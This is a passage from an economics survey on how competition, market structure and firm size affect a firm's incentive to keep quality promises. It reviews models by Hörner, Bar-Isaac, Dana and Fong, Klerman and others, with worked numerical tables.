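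Even without these remedies, a monopolist might behave well for a long time. In Mailath and Samuelson's 2013 survey, the possibility that a firm is committed to keeping its promises still helps a patient firm build a reputation when customers observe its effort imperfectly. Mell cites a 2004 result by Cripps and colleagues that such reputations must eventually break down, though it doesn't establish how soon. They break down because customers who are nearly certain that the firm is committed hardly react to bad news.

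### How rivals restore the threat

Hörner, in *Reputation and Competition*, finds that competition can still discipline a firm even if customers become almost certain that it is good. If other firms have equally good names, a customer only needs to think she could do slightly better elsewhere to leave her firm, even if she still thinks well of it.

His model contains many firms, each too small to affect the market by itself. As before, good firms choose between high and low effort, and inept firms always exert low effort. Customers pay in advance. At first he assumes that all of a firm's customers get the same result and do not see what happens at other firms. At the end of each period customers can leave at no cost, and those who leave can see every firm's price and whether it has existing customers.

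Suppose that all firms start at the same time and charge the same price, whatever their records. In the first period, the product works at 75 percent of firms. Customers for whom it worked now put the probability that their firm is good at 0.6, and the other customers put it at 0.2. Customers in the second group can expect better quality at the same price from another firm chosen at random, so they all leave, and their firms close.

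In the next period, every surviving firm has a clean record, and the same reasoning applies. Hörner therefore concludes in Proposition 1 that only firms that have never failed remain in business, if firms of the same age charge the same price and good firms always exert high effort. Customers don't need to compare records because they can infer from a firm's survival that it has not yet failed.

Customers could not agree to forgive a first failure and leave only after a second, because each customer of a firm with one failure would do better to switch to a firm with none at the same price. The threat to leave is therefore believable in a way that a boycott might not be, since customers leave for their own benefit and don't have to give anything up to discipline the firm.

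After ten successes, by comparison, a failure leaves the monopolist's customers expecting $88.05 of value from the product, against $89.66 after another success. The failure therefore costs the monopolist about $1.60 per customer in the next period. Under competition, customers can get a product with an expected value of $89.66 from a rival at the same price, so they all leave over the $1.60 difference, and the firm loses everything it expected to earn from them.

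Customers' opinion falls by the same amount in both cases, but a monopolist's revenue falls only in proportion, while a competitive firm's revenue drops to zero as soon as its rivals look better. A fixed alternative would not discipline a monopolist either. If customers could always fall back on something worth $80, one failure would not drive them away from a product worth $88 and priced below $8. Competition disciplines a firm in Hörner's model because the alternative improves along with the firm's own reputation.

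### Why prices rise with reputation

In a fuller version of the model, new firms enter every period, so customers can choose between firms with records of different lengths. They will buy from all the firms only if those with better reputations charge correspondingly higher prices. Otherwise everyone would buy from the firms that offered the best value.

In the running example, suppose half of all new firms are good, and keep the effort cost at $3 and the discount factor at 0.8. Hörner's formulas then give these prices and sizes:

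| Successes so far | Expected value of product | Price | Value minus price | Customers per firm (new firm = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $75.00 | –$6.00 | $81 | 1 |
| 1 | $78.00 | –$3.00 | $81 | 4.2 |
| 3 | $83.14 | $2.14 | $81 | 13.9 |
| 5 | $86.51 | $5.51 | $81 | 18.7 |
| 10 | $89.49 | $8.49 | $81 | 11.9 |

A new firm has to pay its first customers $6 each to try the product. Like Shapiro's low introductory prices, this keeps out cheats. A negative price would be odd in a real market, but low effort costs nothing in this model, so an inept firm would profit from any price above zero.

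Success brings future profits worth $12.50 in the next period for every current customer, and failure brings nothing. A good newcomer at first loses $9 per customer, the $6 payment plus $3 of effort, and expects to recover 0.8 × 0.9 × $12.50 = $9. An inept newcomer loses $6 and expects to recover 0.8 × 0.6 × $12.50 = $6. Both types therefore break even over their lives.

The same figures show why good firms make the effort. In today's money, success is worth 0.8 × $12.50 = $10 per current customer, and effort raises the probability of success by 0.3. The expected gain is therefore $3 per customer. This equals the cost of the effort because Hörner sets prices at the lowest level that keeps good firms working, assuming that they work when they are indifferent. Young firms receive most of this reward through growth, and older firms through higher prices.

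After ten successes, a competitive firm charges $8.49 and the monopolist charges $89.49. Yet the monopolist has less at stake in its next result, at most about $6.40 per customer compared with $10 for the competitive firm.

A firm might be tempted to raise its price to pass for a better firm. Its existing customers know how long it has served them well, so they would leave if it charged more than its record justified, and new customers would notice. The model therefore depends on customers seeing both what a firm charges and whether it has kept its existing customers.

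Cutting the price does not win customers either, because Hörner assumes that customers would expect low effort from a firm that did so. He justifies this on the grounds that prices are already as low as they can be without destroying some firm's incentive to work. Suppose a firm with ten successes cut its price from $8.49 to $7.49. Customers expecting low effort would value the product at $60, so the offer would be worth only $52.51 to them and they would stay away. If they still expected high effort, the offer would be worth $82 instead of $81, and the firm would attract customers from everywhere.

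This is open to Kranton's objection that a one-period discount does not change what a firm would lose later by cheating. Hörner concedes that a sophisticated customer might take a low price as a sign that the firm expects more business in future, and so has more reason to work. The customers' suspicion of discounts in his model and in Rasmusen's draft is therefore only one of the beliefs that could prove correct.

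### How much the result depends on its assumptions

In the model with entry, high effort can continue only if its cost is below a limit. Let α be the success rate under high effort, β the rate under low effort, φ₀ the share of good firms among newcomers, and c the cost of effort as a fraction of the value of a working product. The limit is:

c < δ(α − β)²(1 − φ₀)/α

In the example, the limit is 0.04, or $4. The firm would therefore not keep up effort that costs it $5, even though that effort is worth $30 to the customer. If low effort succeeded 80 percent of the time instead of 60, customers would learn less about the firm from a failure, and the limit would fall to about 44 cents for effort worth $10. Hörner warns that competition is unlikely to help much when customers have poor information and firms can control quality only partly and at a high cost.

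The limit on the cost of effort also falls when more newcomers are good. If 90 percent of them were good, customers would pay an established firm at most $3 more than a new one, so the established firm would have less to lose and the limit would be 80 cents. Reputation therefore disciplines older firms partly because customers have reason to doubt new ones.

The rule that customers leave a firm after one failure depends on firms of the same age charging the same price. In his discussion of robustness, Hörner allows an unlucky firm to keep some of its customers by charging less. This reduces the punishment for failure, and it also reduces the reward for success, because fewer customers are looking for a new firm. Reputations then survive only if effort costs the firm very little and customers have a very poor alternative to buying.

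In the example, a firm that failed after ten successes could make up for it by charging about $1.60 less than a firm that had succeeded again. If it kept all its customers that way, it would lose no more than the monopolist did. Competition would then have to provide the incentive by moving customers towards successful firms. The working paper version, *Reputation and competition* (Hörner, 1999), includes a thought experiment in which a firm that fails misses one step of growth and one price increase but never loses its existing customers. High effort can continue if successful firms keep growing fast enough, but it eventually stops if the number of customers per firm stays constant.

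Hörner's draft also covers the case where customers leave only after a second failure. In the simpler version without new entrants, the price in the running example eventually settles $2.25 above the cost of effort if customers leave after one failure. If they wait for a second, the margin must be about $5.06. Customers can therefore be more forgiving, but they have to pay more to keep firms honest.

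The disadvantage of strict customers is that they drive many good firms out of business. A good firm has a one-in-ten chance of failing each period, so only about 35 percent survive ten periods. Among firms that fail after ten successes, about 94 percent are good. Customers know this and leave anyway, because an equally priced firm without a failure is a slightly better bet.

This harshness comes largely from the assumption that all of a firm's customers get the same result, and Hörner relaxes that too. Suppose results vary between customers, with a good firm satisfying 90 percent of them each period and an inept firm 60 percent, and only dissatisfied customers leave. A good firm then loses a tenth of its existing customers each period instead of running a one-in-ten risk of losing them all. Effort still saves it 30 percent of its customers, and Hörner finds that high effort is possible under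 very similar conditions. So bad luck need not ruin good firms where failures are small and scattered, as they might be in a restaurant, but it remains a danger where one failure affects everyone at once.

He assumes throughout that customers can leave for free, and he says that the result fails without this assumption. After a long enough run of successes, a failure changes customers' opinions so little that any fixed switching cost will keep them from leaving. For example, after twenty successes, one failure lowers the expected value of the product by about three cents. Even if a customer expected this shortfall to last forever, it would be worth less than 20 cents to her, so a 20-cent switching cost is enough to keep her. Sellers in a market with many competitors and small switching costs can therefore become complacent in the same way as a monopolist.

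Lasting doubt might also solve this problem. In the earlier example with changes of ownership, a failure always reduced the product's expected value by several dollars, so a switching cost of a few cents should not stop customers from leaving. The 1999 draft shows that customers still leave after one failure when owners can secretly sell their firms, although it does not add switching costs to that case.

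Customers also need rivals they can trust. Hörner notes that the result fails if customers are unsure how much effort the remaining firms make on average, because a disappointed customer may then have no clear reason to expect better elsewhere. In his draft, he also leaves open the question of where trustworthy rivals come from. Good and inept firms both break even over their lives, so no firm would pay anything to become a good one.

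Rivals can discipline a firm even if they are few or less well known. Hörner argues that competition from younger firms with weaker reputations and lower prices is enough to discipline a firm with an excellent name. His proof treats each firm as too small to influence the others, so it does not cover a market in which two or three large firms respond to one another. Rob and Sekiguchi's two-firm model suggests that the threat of losing customers can still work in such a market, since all customers move to the rival when quality falls too low.

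## Does some competition work better than none or a great deal?

A firm with a few rivals will sometimes keep a promise that it would break if it had none or a great many. Rivals give disappointed customers somewhere else to go, which disciplines firms in Hörner's model. They also reduce the profit margin that makes honesty worthwhile, which is Kranton's concern. Bar-Isaac models both effects together and asks which is stronger as the number of rivals grows.

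### One tempted firm and its rivals

Only one firm in the model can cheat. In each period it chooses between high quality *h*, which costs *c* per unit, and low quality *l*, which costs nothing. Its *n* rivals always supply high quality. Every firm decides how much to sell, and prices adjust until customers buy the total. At the end of the period, customers discover the quality supplied by the firm that can cheat. If it has cheated even once, they expect low quality from it forever, so it has no reason to supply high quality again.

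Let θ measure how closely the firms' products substitute for one another, from 0 for unrelated products to 1 for perfect substitutes. As before, *G* is the firm's profit per period if customers trust it and *B* its profit if they don't. *D* is its profit in the one period when it cheats customers who still trust it. Bar-Isaac derives:

G = h²(1 − c)² / [2(2 + θn)²]

D = h²(2 + θcn)² / [8(2 + θn)²]

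B = ½ × {[2l + θl(n − 1) − θhn(1 − c)] / [(2 + θn)(2 − θ)]}²

If the top line in the formula for *B* is zero or negative, a distrusted firm sells nothing and *B* is zero. The firm stays honest if a stream of honest profits is worth at least as much as one period of cheating followed by distrust:

G/(1 − δ) ≥ D + δB/(1 − δ)

This is the promise-keeping condition again, with D − G as the saving *s*. Solving it for the discount factor gives:

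δ ≥ (D − G)/(D − B)

The right-hand side is the lowest discount factor at which the firm keeps its promise. When this cutoff is lower, less patient firms also keep their promises.

Suppose h = 1, l = 0.8, c = 0.1 and θ = 1. High quality then costs a tenth of the highest price anyone would pay. With two rivals, *G* is 0.0253, *D* is 0.0378 and *B* is 0.0113, so the cutoff is 0.0125/0.0266, or 0.47. The table repeats the calculation for other numbers of rivals.

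| Rivals | HHI | Honest profit (*G*) | Profit when cheating (*D*) | Distrusted profit (*B*) | Gain from cheating (*D* − *G*) | Later loss per period (*G* − *B*) | Lowest δ for honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 101.3 | 125.0 | 80.0 | 23.8 | 21.3 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 5,000 | 45.0 | 61.3 | 27.2 | 16.3 | 17.8 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 3,333 | 25.3 | 37.8 | 11.3 | 12.5 | 14.1 | 0.47 |
| 4 | 2,000 | 11.3 | 20.0 | 2.2 | 8.8 | 9.0 | 0.49 |
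| 8 | 1,111 | 4.1 | 9.8 | 0 | 5.8 | 4.1 | 0.59 |
| 20 | 476 | 0.8 | 4.1 | 0 | 3.3 | 0.8 | 0.80 |

*Own calculation from Bar-Isaac's formulas, with profits multiplied by 1,000. The HHI is for a market in which the firm is honest and all firms have equal shares.*

The first two rivals make honesty easier because they reduce a distrusted firm's profit by a larger share than an honest firm's. A monopolist that has lost its customers' trust still earns 79 percent of its honest profit, since customers prefer a poor product to none. A distrusted firm with two rivals earns only 44 percent. Between the first and third rows, the gain from cheating falls by 47 percent, while the loss from being distrusted in each later period falls by only 34 percent.

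With eight rivals, a distrusted firm already sells nothing, so adding rivals can't make its punishment worse, but it still reduces the profit from being honest. Between eight and twenty rivals, that profit falls by 79 percent, while the gain from cheating falls by only 43 percent. Cheating always saves 0.10 on each unit, while the honest margin shrinks from 0.09 to 0.04. Because cheating lowers its costs, the firm also wants to sell more when it cheats. With twenty rivals, it would sell more than twice as much in that period as it would by being honest. As the number of rivals grows without limit, the cutoff approaches 1, and no firm is patient enough to stay honest.

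### How much the first few rivals help

In this example, competition helps only firms within a narrow range of patience to keep their promises. A firm with a discount factor of 0.48 keeps its promise when it has one, two or three rivals, but not when it has none or four. A firm with a discount factor of 0.6 keeps its promise as a monopolist but would break it with nine rivals, so competition can only make it less honest.

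The benefit also depends on how useful a poor product is. If *l* is 0.5 instead of 0.8, a distrusted monopolist keeps only 31 percent of its profit. The cutoff is then 0.25 with no rivals, 0.27 with one and 0.33 with two, and it keeps rising as more rivals enter. A few rivals help only if the monopolist could have kept most of its business after a breach.

Bar-Isaac's examples show that the range of competition that keeps a firm honest can be wide. In one, the firm is honest with 3 to 23 rivals but not with fewer or more, although his formulas put the upper limit at 25. Customers in this example value low quality almost as much as high quality, so a monopolist would have little to fear from being found out.

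Bar-Isaac also varies θ while keeping five rivals in the market. A firm with a discount factor of 0.485 is honest if the products are unrelated, cheats if they are weak substitutes, is honest at a θ of about 0.7 or 0.8, and cheats again if they are nearly identical. The number of firms never changes, so the HHI could not predict any of these reversals. But the discount factor needed for honesty moves only between about 0.48 and 0.49, so a slightly more patient firm would be honest throughout. Bar-Isaac published a version of the paper in 2005 as *Imperfect competition and reputational commitment*.

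A firm may therefore want more competition. A consultancy could let some of its partners leave to start their own firm, or a manufacturer could license its technology, if the extra rival would make customers trust the original firm. Bar-Isaac gives an example of a firm that customers cannot trust when it has three rivals but can trust when it has four, and the firm earns more with four. By his formulas, however, this happens only if the firm's discount factor is almost exactly 0.43. In the worked example above, a monopolist with a discount factor of 0.48 would not add a rival to gain customers' trust, because it earns 80 as a known supplier of low quality and would earn 45 as an honest firm with one rival.

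### Why the rivals must stay trustworthy

The model assumes customers can always turn to honest rivals. In an appendix, Bar-Isaac lets every firm choose its quality, so a breach's effect on the other firms' reputations matters.

If one firm's breach leads customers to expect low quality from every firm, a disappointed customer has no better firm to go to, and the firm that cheated keeps 79 percent of its honest profit however many rivals it has. In the worked example, the first few rivals would then no longer help, since the cutoff would rise from 0.53 with no rivals to 0.63 with one, 0.70 with two and 0.79 with four.

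Bar-Isaac proves that all firms can be honest under this punishment if they are patient enough. Customers would punish the cheat more if they kept trusting the innocent firms, but he does not show when those firms would deserve that trust. He gets a clear non-monotonic result for this version of the model only by adding a fixed benefit from honesty, such as pride in the product or a better reputation for the firm's other products.

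The pattern is then the reverse of the one in the table. In one of his examples, all firms can be honest if each has at most eight rivals or at least about sixty, but not if each has twenty. With very many rivals, a firm sells so little that the gain from cheating is smaller than the fixed benefit. The model therefore supports the claim that more competition can strengthen or weaken the incentive to keep promises, but it doesn't establish that a moderate amount is generally best.

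### How a price truce can protect quality

Bar-Isaac leaves out tacit collusion on price, an omission he acknowledges may be serious. Dana and Fong (2011) make such collusion central in *Product quality, reputation, and market structure*. In their model, each firm chooses its price and quality together, and customers learn the quality only after using the product. They find that an oligopoly, a market with a few sellers, can sustain high quality even when both monopoly and competition can produce only low quality. A firm that cheats in an oligopoly loses its reputation and also ends the cooperation on price.

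Suppose, as before, that high quality costs $10 to produce and low quality costs $6, and that customers would pay at most $16 for high quality and $11 for low quality. A trusted monopolist charges $16 and earns $6 per customer. If customers stop trusting it, it can still sell them low quality for $11 and earn $5. Cheating earns it an extra $4 per customer once but loses it only $1 per customer in each later period, so it is honest only if its discount factor is at least 0.8.

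Now suppose two firms share the customers equally and both charge $16. If either firm cheats or cuts its price, a price war follows in which both sell low quality at cost and earn nothing. Cheating still gains a firm $4 per customer, but the firm now loses $6 per customer in each later period, so a discount factor of 0.4 is enough to keep it honest.

The firms must also resist cutting prices. Customers would expect low quality from a firm that started a price war, because it would have no future margin to protect. It would have to charge just under $11 and would earn about $5 from every customer in the market for one period. If it keeps to the truce, it earns $6 from half of those customers in every period. A discount factor of 0.4 is again enough.

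A truce on prices is harder to keep among more firms, because each has a smaller share of the profit but could still win the whole market by cutting its price. Firms can make undercutting less tempting by settling on a lower price, but the smaller margin makes cheating on quality more tempting. The next table gives the price that balances the two temptations.

| Sellers | Price of high quality | Lowest δ for honesty |
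|---|---|---|
| 1 | $16.00 | 0.80 |
| 2 | $16.00 | 0.40 |
| 3 | $13.50 | 0.53 |
| 5 | $12.25 | 0.64 |
| 10 | $11.56 | 0.72 |
| Very many | $11.00 | 0.80 |

*Own illustration; the figures are not Dana and Fong's.*

In Dana and Fong's model, high quality is easiest to sustain with two sellers and becomes harder as their number grows, until a crowded market does no better than a monopoly. They report that this inverted U also holds in several more general versions of the model. The effect is much larger than in the example from Bar-Isaac's model, where adding the first two rivals lowered the cutoff only from 0.53 to 0.47.

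### What customers pay for the truce

The price truce protects quality by keeping prices high, so customers may not benefit from it. Suppose firms have a discount factor of 0.6. A monopolist cannot be trusted and sells low quality for $11, which leaves customers with no gain. Two firms can sell high quality at any price from about $12.67 to $16. At $12.67, the lowest price at which they would still be honest, each customer gains $3.33. With twenty firms, there is no truce and customers cannot trust firms to provide high quality, so they get low quality for $6 and each gains $5.

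Customers in the example can therefore be better off with two sellers than with one, but are best off with many sellers of a poor product. They would prefer high quality to the $6 product only if it cost less than $11, and they cannot trust firms with a discount factor of 0.6 at such a price. The total gain per customer is still larger with two honest firms, $6 instead of $5, but the firms' share of it rises with the price, from $2.67 at $12.67 to the whole $6 at $16. The comparison would change if low quality harmed people other than the customers.

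A high price doesn't prove that the product is good, either. The same two firms could maintain a truce at $11 while selling low quality. They would earn $5 per customer instead of $6, so they would rather be trusted, but customers who expected low quality would have no reason to pay more. An antitrust authority that tolerated the truce for the sake of quality might end up with higher prices and no better quality.

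Even honest firms sometimes supply faulty products by accident. If each of two honest firms has a one-in-ten chance of doing so in each period, at least one will do so about once every five periods. A price war after every fault would soon destroy the profits that were meant to keep the firms honest.

Customers can avoid this by moving to the other firm after a fault, as they do in Rob and Sekiguchi's two-firm model, described earlier. Suppose a product is worth $100 if it works. It works three-quarters of the time if the firm spends $35 per customer on effort, and a quarter of the time if it doesn't. Effort raises the chance of success by 50 percentage points, so a failure must cost the firm at least $70 in future profit to make the effort worthwhile.

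An honest monopolist would fail in a quarter of all periods and incur penalties averaging $17.50 a period, leaving it at most $75 − $35 − $17.50 = $22.50 per customer. It can earn $25 by never making the effort and charging accordingly, so it won't make the effort, however patient it is.

With two firms, each failure can send all the customers to the rival until the rival fails. At a discount factor of 0.95, having the customers next period instead of waiting for them has a present value of about $72, which is just enough to justify the effort. The penalty also wastes nothing, because the rival earns whatever the failing firm loses. But the arrangement still depends on a truce, since only the threat of a price war keeps the idle firm from going after its rival's customers, and customers may pay the full expected value of $75 for the product.

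### What happens when firms can enter

Bar-Isaac takes the number of firms as given, whereas Vanin (2009), in *Competition, Reputation and Cheating*, lets firms decide whether to enter. Each entrant pays a fixed cost and chooses its quality once, then sells to customers twice. Customers discover the quality after the first sale and then won't buy low quality at a profitable price. A cheat therefore saves money on the first sale and then leaves, while an honest firm earns a profit on the second.

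Vanin shows in the companion paper discussed earlier that every entrant chooses high quality if customers value it enough. If they value it less, honest firms cannot afford introductory prices low enough to keep dishonest firms out. Some firms then cheat, and customers know this but can't tell which ones. In this case, a firm with no rivals would choose low quality, because repeat sales would not cover the extra cost of high quality.

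Vanin finds that closer substitutes tend to reduce average quality. Honest firms have to compete for two sales, so they lose profit on both. Cheats have lower costs and would choose a lower introductory price, but they charge the same one as honest firms. Competition lowers that price, and the cheats sell more.

The number of firms has no such clear effect, because the effect of entry depends on whether the new firm is honest. Another honest firm makes the second sale less profitable, so cheating becomes relatively more attractive. A cheat leaves before the second sale, so its entry makes honesty relatively more attractive.

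Suppose high quality costs $10 and low quality $6, customers will pay at most $12 and $6 for them, and ten firms enter. By Vanin's formulas, honesty and dishonesty are equally profitable when about 77 percent of firms are honest if the products are unrelated, and when about 68 percent are honest if the products are very close substitutes. With moderately close substitutes, increasing the number of firms from five to twenty lowers this share only from 71 to 70 percent. In this example, competition has almost no effect on honesty when measured by the number of firms, but reduces it when measured by how readily customers switch between products.

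Vanin suggests that if quality mattered moderately to customers, the pattern would be closer to the right-hand side of Bar-Isaac's curve. High entry costs would keep the number of firms small and all of them would be honest, while low entry costs would let in many firms, some of which would cheat. He expects this result but does not work out the case.

Quality can stay high under free entry even when firms don't collude on price. In *Reputation and Competition in a Hidden Action Model*, Fedele and Tedeschi (2014) let firms enter freely and compete on price, and they find an equilibrium with high quality and positive profits. Customers in their model have the suspicion of discounts that Rasmusen defended and Kranton disputed. A firm that undercuts its rivals therefore loses customers, so high quality doesn't require a market with few enough firms to cooperate on price.

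Fedele and Tedeschi also assume that news of cheating spreads faster when the firm is large. They point out that more financial analysts follow big companies than small ones. Under this assumption, the quality a firm can credibly promise rises with its market share, because a larger firm is more likely to be caught. They acknowledge that news about large firms could travel more slowly in some markets.

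## Does a dominant firm have more to lose?

A dominant firm has more future sales that depend on its name than a small one does. If it sells several products under that name, misconduct in one could also reduce sales of the others. Klein and Leffler made this point about diversified firms in 1981. If customers react to one bad product by buying less of everything the firm makes, the firm puts all of its brand-name capital at risk with each product. A firm with ten product lines would then risk the profit on all ten to save money on one.

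Klerman notes in a draft of *Reputational Economies of Scale* (later published as Klerman and de Figueiredo 2020) that most scholars of law and economics have long assumed that firms with more sales are more trustworthy because they have more to lose. The assumption helps them explain why investors rely on accounting firms to vouch for companies' books, and why mass-market products are likely to be safer than others. Customers sometimes punish a whole brand for one product. Rasmusen's *Leveraging of Reputation through Umbrella Branding* cites a 2001 study of supermarket scanner data by Swaminathan, Fox and Reddy, in which a grocery brand's existing customers bought less of the brand after a new product carrying its name failed.

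### Why size alone makes no difference

A larger firm also saves more by cheating. In the basic premium formula, doubling a firm's sales doubles both the saving and the future loss, so the lowest price at which customers can trust it stays the same.

A larger firm has a stronger incentive to keep its promises only if the future business it would lose by breaking them grows faster with size than the money it would save. Iacobucci (2012), in *Reputational Economies of Scale, with Application to Law Firms*, argues that this can happen when a firm sells its products at different times. For example, a law firm might have twelve lawyers who each finish one large case a year. If they all finish in December, the firm can cut corners on all twelve cases before any client finds out. If one finishes each month, and news of poor work spreads within the month, the firm can cut corners on only one case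 before it loses the rest of its business.

Staggering the cases has the same effect as more frequent purchases. The interest rate in the premium formula falls from 10 percent a year to about 0.8 percent a month, so a saving of $4 requires a premium of about 3 cents instead of 40. A lawyer who worked alone on one case a year would still need 40 cents.

Size can also make cheating easier to conceal. Rasmusen describes a model by Cai and Obara in which customers judge a firm by the average quality of everything it sells. A large firm is then more tempted to cheat in a few of its markets, because they account for only a small part of its sales and cheating there barely lowers the average.

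### Promises that cost the same at any size

Size helps most clearly when keeping a promise has a fixed cost, as with the safety test discussed earlier. Fishman and Rob (2005), in *Is Bigger Better?*, use such a cost to explain why firms with many customers might invest more in quality. Each period, a firm chooses how much to spend on quality. Spending more makes it more likely that everything it sells that period will be good, and the cost doesn't depend on how many customers it has.

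Firms gain customers by word of mouth. Each customer buys for one period and then leaves the market. Some departing customers tell a newcomer about their firm's record. The newcomer can follow the recommendation or try a firm at random.

Suppose 100 newcomers find each firm by chance each period and 80 percent of departing customers pass on its name. Suppose also that newcomers follow a recommendation only if the firm's last product was good. A firm that has just failed serves 100 customers. After one success it serves 180, after two 244, and after five about 369. A failure at any point takes it back to 100.

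A failure therefore loses the firm with 100 customers 80 of those it would have had next period, and the firm with 369 customers 295. A given reduction in the risk of failure costs both firms the same amount, so the larger firm has a reason to spend more on it. Fishman and Rob find an equilibrium in which spending, quality and price all rise with the length of a firm's good record. Most of the larger firm's advantage would disappear if it had to spend the money separately on each customer, because the cost would grow in proportion to the number of customers at risk.

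Even with a fixed cost, large firms may not behave well. Fishman and Rob's basic model has a second equilibrium in which customers ignore firms' records and no firm invests. The model has so many firms that even the largest has a negligible market share. It therefore supports the claim that a firm with more customers may take more care, but it doesn't show that dominating a market adds to this effect.

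They cite Cabral and Hortaçsu's study of eBay sellers as support. After a seller's first negative review, its sales grew more slowly and further negative reviews arrived about twice as fast. The seller may have stopped trying because it had less reputation to protect. But the figures would look similar if the first complaint had only revealed that the seller was already careless, or had made later buyers more willing to complain.

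### Are large firms easier to catch?

Klerman argues that size can strengthen a firm's incentive to keep its promises even when the cost of quality rises with every unit sold, because customers are more likely to catch a large firm that breaks them. A manufacturer that skimps on safety may get away with it on any one product, but if it sells enough of them, at least one will probably cause an accident.

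Let ρ be the chance that any one bad unit exposes the firm, and N the number of units it sells in a period. If it cheats on all of them, the probability that customers find out is:

q = 1 − (1 − ρ)ᴺ

In the notation used earlier, the lowest trustworthy price is then:

p ≥ c_H + r(c_H − c_L)/q

The table uses the earlier costs of $10 and $6, an interest rate of 10 percent and a one-in-a-thousand chance that a bad unit exposes the firm.

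| Units sold per period | Chance of being caught | Lowest trustworthy price |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | $14.20 |
| 1,000 | 63% | $10.63 |
| 10,000 | Nearly 100% | $10.40 |
| 1,000,000 | Nearly 100% | $10.40 |

A firm selling 1,000 units can undercut one selling 100 and still be honest. Klerman concludes that larger firms will force smaller ones out, so some markets may be concentrated partly because customers need sellers they can trust. But a firm with a million sales is no more trustworthy in this example than one with 10,000, so ten firms of the smaller size could share a market without any loss of honesty. A firm would need millions of sales to get the full benefit only if bad products were rarely detected, say once in a million units.

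He finds a similar advantage when customers are unsure whether a firm is committed to quality or opportunistic. Suppose the firm will trade for two periods, high quality costs 30 percent of its price, low quality costs nothing and the discount factor is 0.9. If customers are certain to detect low quality, an opportunistic firm will provide high quality in the first period as long as they initially see at least a one-in-three chance that it is committed. If they have only an even chance of detecting it, they must initially see at least a two-in-three chance.

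Failures are also easier to interpret when a firm sells many units. One defective unit in ten may be bad luck, but 100,000 in a million point to poor quality control. Klerman also expects the media to report defects at large firms more widely. These arguments assume that breaking a promise affects what customers experience, but skipping a safety test may not.

People may also judge large firms more harshly. The American Marketing Association's *Why Do Small Brands Get Better Reviews?* (2026) describes research in which larger companies received less favourable word of mouth than small ones. The researchers attribute this to customers' greater empathy for small firms. Harsher judgement strengthens a large firm's incentive to keep its promises only if people react more strongly when a large firm breaks its word. If they criticise it however it behaves, it loses profit whether it is honest or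 not.

Even if large firms turn out to be more honest, their size may be the result of their honesty. In Rogerson (1981), *Legal Remedies and Reputation as Solutions to Moral Hazard in Contracting*, customers sometimes misjudge the quality of their purchases, so a dishonest firm can survive for years. But honest firms lose fewer customers and attract more new ones, so they end up larger.

Suppose an honest firm loses 10 percent of its customers each period and a dishonest one loses 20 percent, while both attract equal numbers of newcomers. The honest firm will eventually have twice as many customers. Ignoring interest, honesty is then at least as profitable as dishonesty if the price is at least $14. At $14, the honest firm earns $4 per customer and the dishonest firm earns $8, so their total profits are equal. If newcomers were also twice as likely to choose an honest firm, it would have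 four times as many customers, and the minimum price would fall to about $11.33. When customers are poor judges of quality, the difference in size shrinks and honesty requires a higher price.

### Profit that survives a broken promise

Profit from customers who would stay after a breach gives a dominant firm no reason to keep its promises, so it is a mistake to count all of the firm's future profit when arguing that it has more to lose.

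The basic premium formula assumes that every customer leaves a firm that cheats. Suppose instead that a share λ leave once they discover the breach, and the others stay and keep paying the same price for low quality. An honest firm earns p − c_H per customer in every period. A dishonest firm earns p − c_L from everyone at first and from the remaining 1 − λ afterwards. Honesty pays if:

(p − c_H)(1 + r)/r ≥ (p − c_L)(1 + (1 − λ)/r)

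Solving for the price gives:

p ≥ c_L + (1 + r)(c_H − c_L)/λ

| Customers who leave after a breach | Lowest price at which the firm is honest | Margin over honest cost |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $10.40 | $0.40 |
| 80% | $11.50 | $1.50 |
| 50% | $14.80 | $4.80 |
| 30% | $20.67 | $10.67 |
| 10% | $50.00 | $40.00 |

*Own calculation, with c_H = $10, c_L = $6 and r = 10 percent.*

If half the customers leave when a firm breaks its promises, the firm needs a profit margin twelve times as large to make keeping them worthwhile as it would if all the customers left. If no customers would leave, no price is high enough to give the firm that incentive.

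Suppose a dominant firm charges $16 and would lose 40 percent of its customers if it cheated, while a competitive firm charges $10.50 and would lose them all. Later profits are worth $60 per customer to the dominant firm and $5 to the competitive firm, yet only the dominant firm cheats. Including the current period, it earns $66 per customer by being honest and $70 by cheating, while the competitive firm earns $5.50 by being honest and $4.50 by cheating. Having a thousand times as many customers would not change the dominant firm's choice.

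A high margin can keep a firm honest even when only a minority of its customers are prepared to leave. At $16, the dominant firm would be honest if 44 percent of its customers were prepared to leave, while the competitive firm would be honest only if nearly all of its customers were. But a firm often earns a high margin because its customers have nowhere else to go.

Customers who stay after a breach may at least refuse to pay the old price. In Rasmusen's model, a monopolist that cheats can still sell its product, but only for what low quality is worth to customers. If that is $11, the firm still earns $5 a unit after cheating, so the lowest price at which it would keep its promise is $15.40, which is $5 higher than under competition.

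In Rasmusen's model, competition does not make high quality easier to sustain. He proves that high quality is possible under monopoly exactly when it is possible under competition. In this example, both require customers to value high quality at least $4.40 more than low quality. Suppose they value high quality at only $15. A monopolist would need to charge $15.40 to be honest, and nobody would pay that. Competitive firms would be honest at $10.40, but customers would still choose low quality, because they would gain $5 by buying it at its cost of $6 and only $4.60 by buying high quality.

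The equivalence depends on customers distrusting any firm that cuts its price below the honest level, and Kranton disputed that belief. But if Rasmusen is right, a monopolist's larger profit does not generally give it a stronger incentive than competitive firms have to keep a promise about a single product.

A large firm can have a stronger incentive to keep a promise than a small one, even if its customers are less able to leave, when keeping the promise costs the same at any size. Suppose a safety test costs $40 million, and each customer a firm would lose by skipping it is worth $40 in future profit. If a firm has 100 million customers and only 2 percent of them would leave, skipping the test would lose it $80 million, so it runs the test. A firm with 500,000 customers would lose at most $20 million, so it skips the test.

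However, if the test also delays a release and costs each firm $1 per customer in lost sales, the larger firm saves $140 million by skipping it, and the $80 million loss is no longer enough to deter it. The argument from size works only if most of the cost of keeping the promise doesn't depend on the number of customers.

### Using one product's profit to guarantee another

Umbrella branding means selling different products under one name. Rasmusen asks when this lets a firm use its profit on one product to guarantee the quality of another. He assumes that customers who catch the firm cheating on either product will expect low quality from both.

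Suppose a monopolist sells 1,000 units a period at $16 each. High quality costs $10 a unit to make and low quality costs $6, and customers would not knowingly buy low quality. The monopolist earns $6,000 a period but needs only $400 of that to stay honest about this product, which leaves $5,600 spare. It then puts its name on a second product with the same unit costs and sales of 20,000 units a period, for which specialist firms must charge $10.40 to be trusted. The spare profit covers 28 cents of the 40-cent premium on each unit, so customers can trust the monopolist at any price of $10.12 or more. It can take the whole market from the specialists without giving up any profit on its first product.

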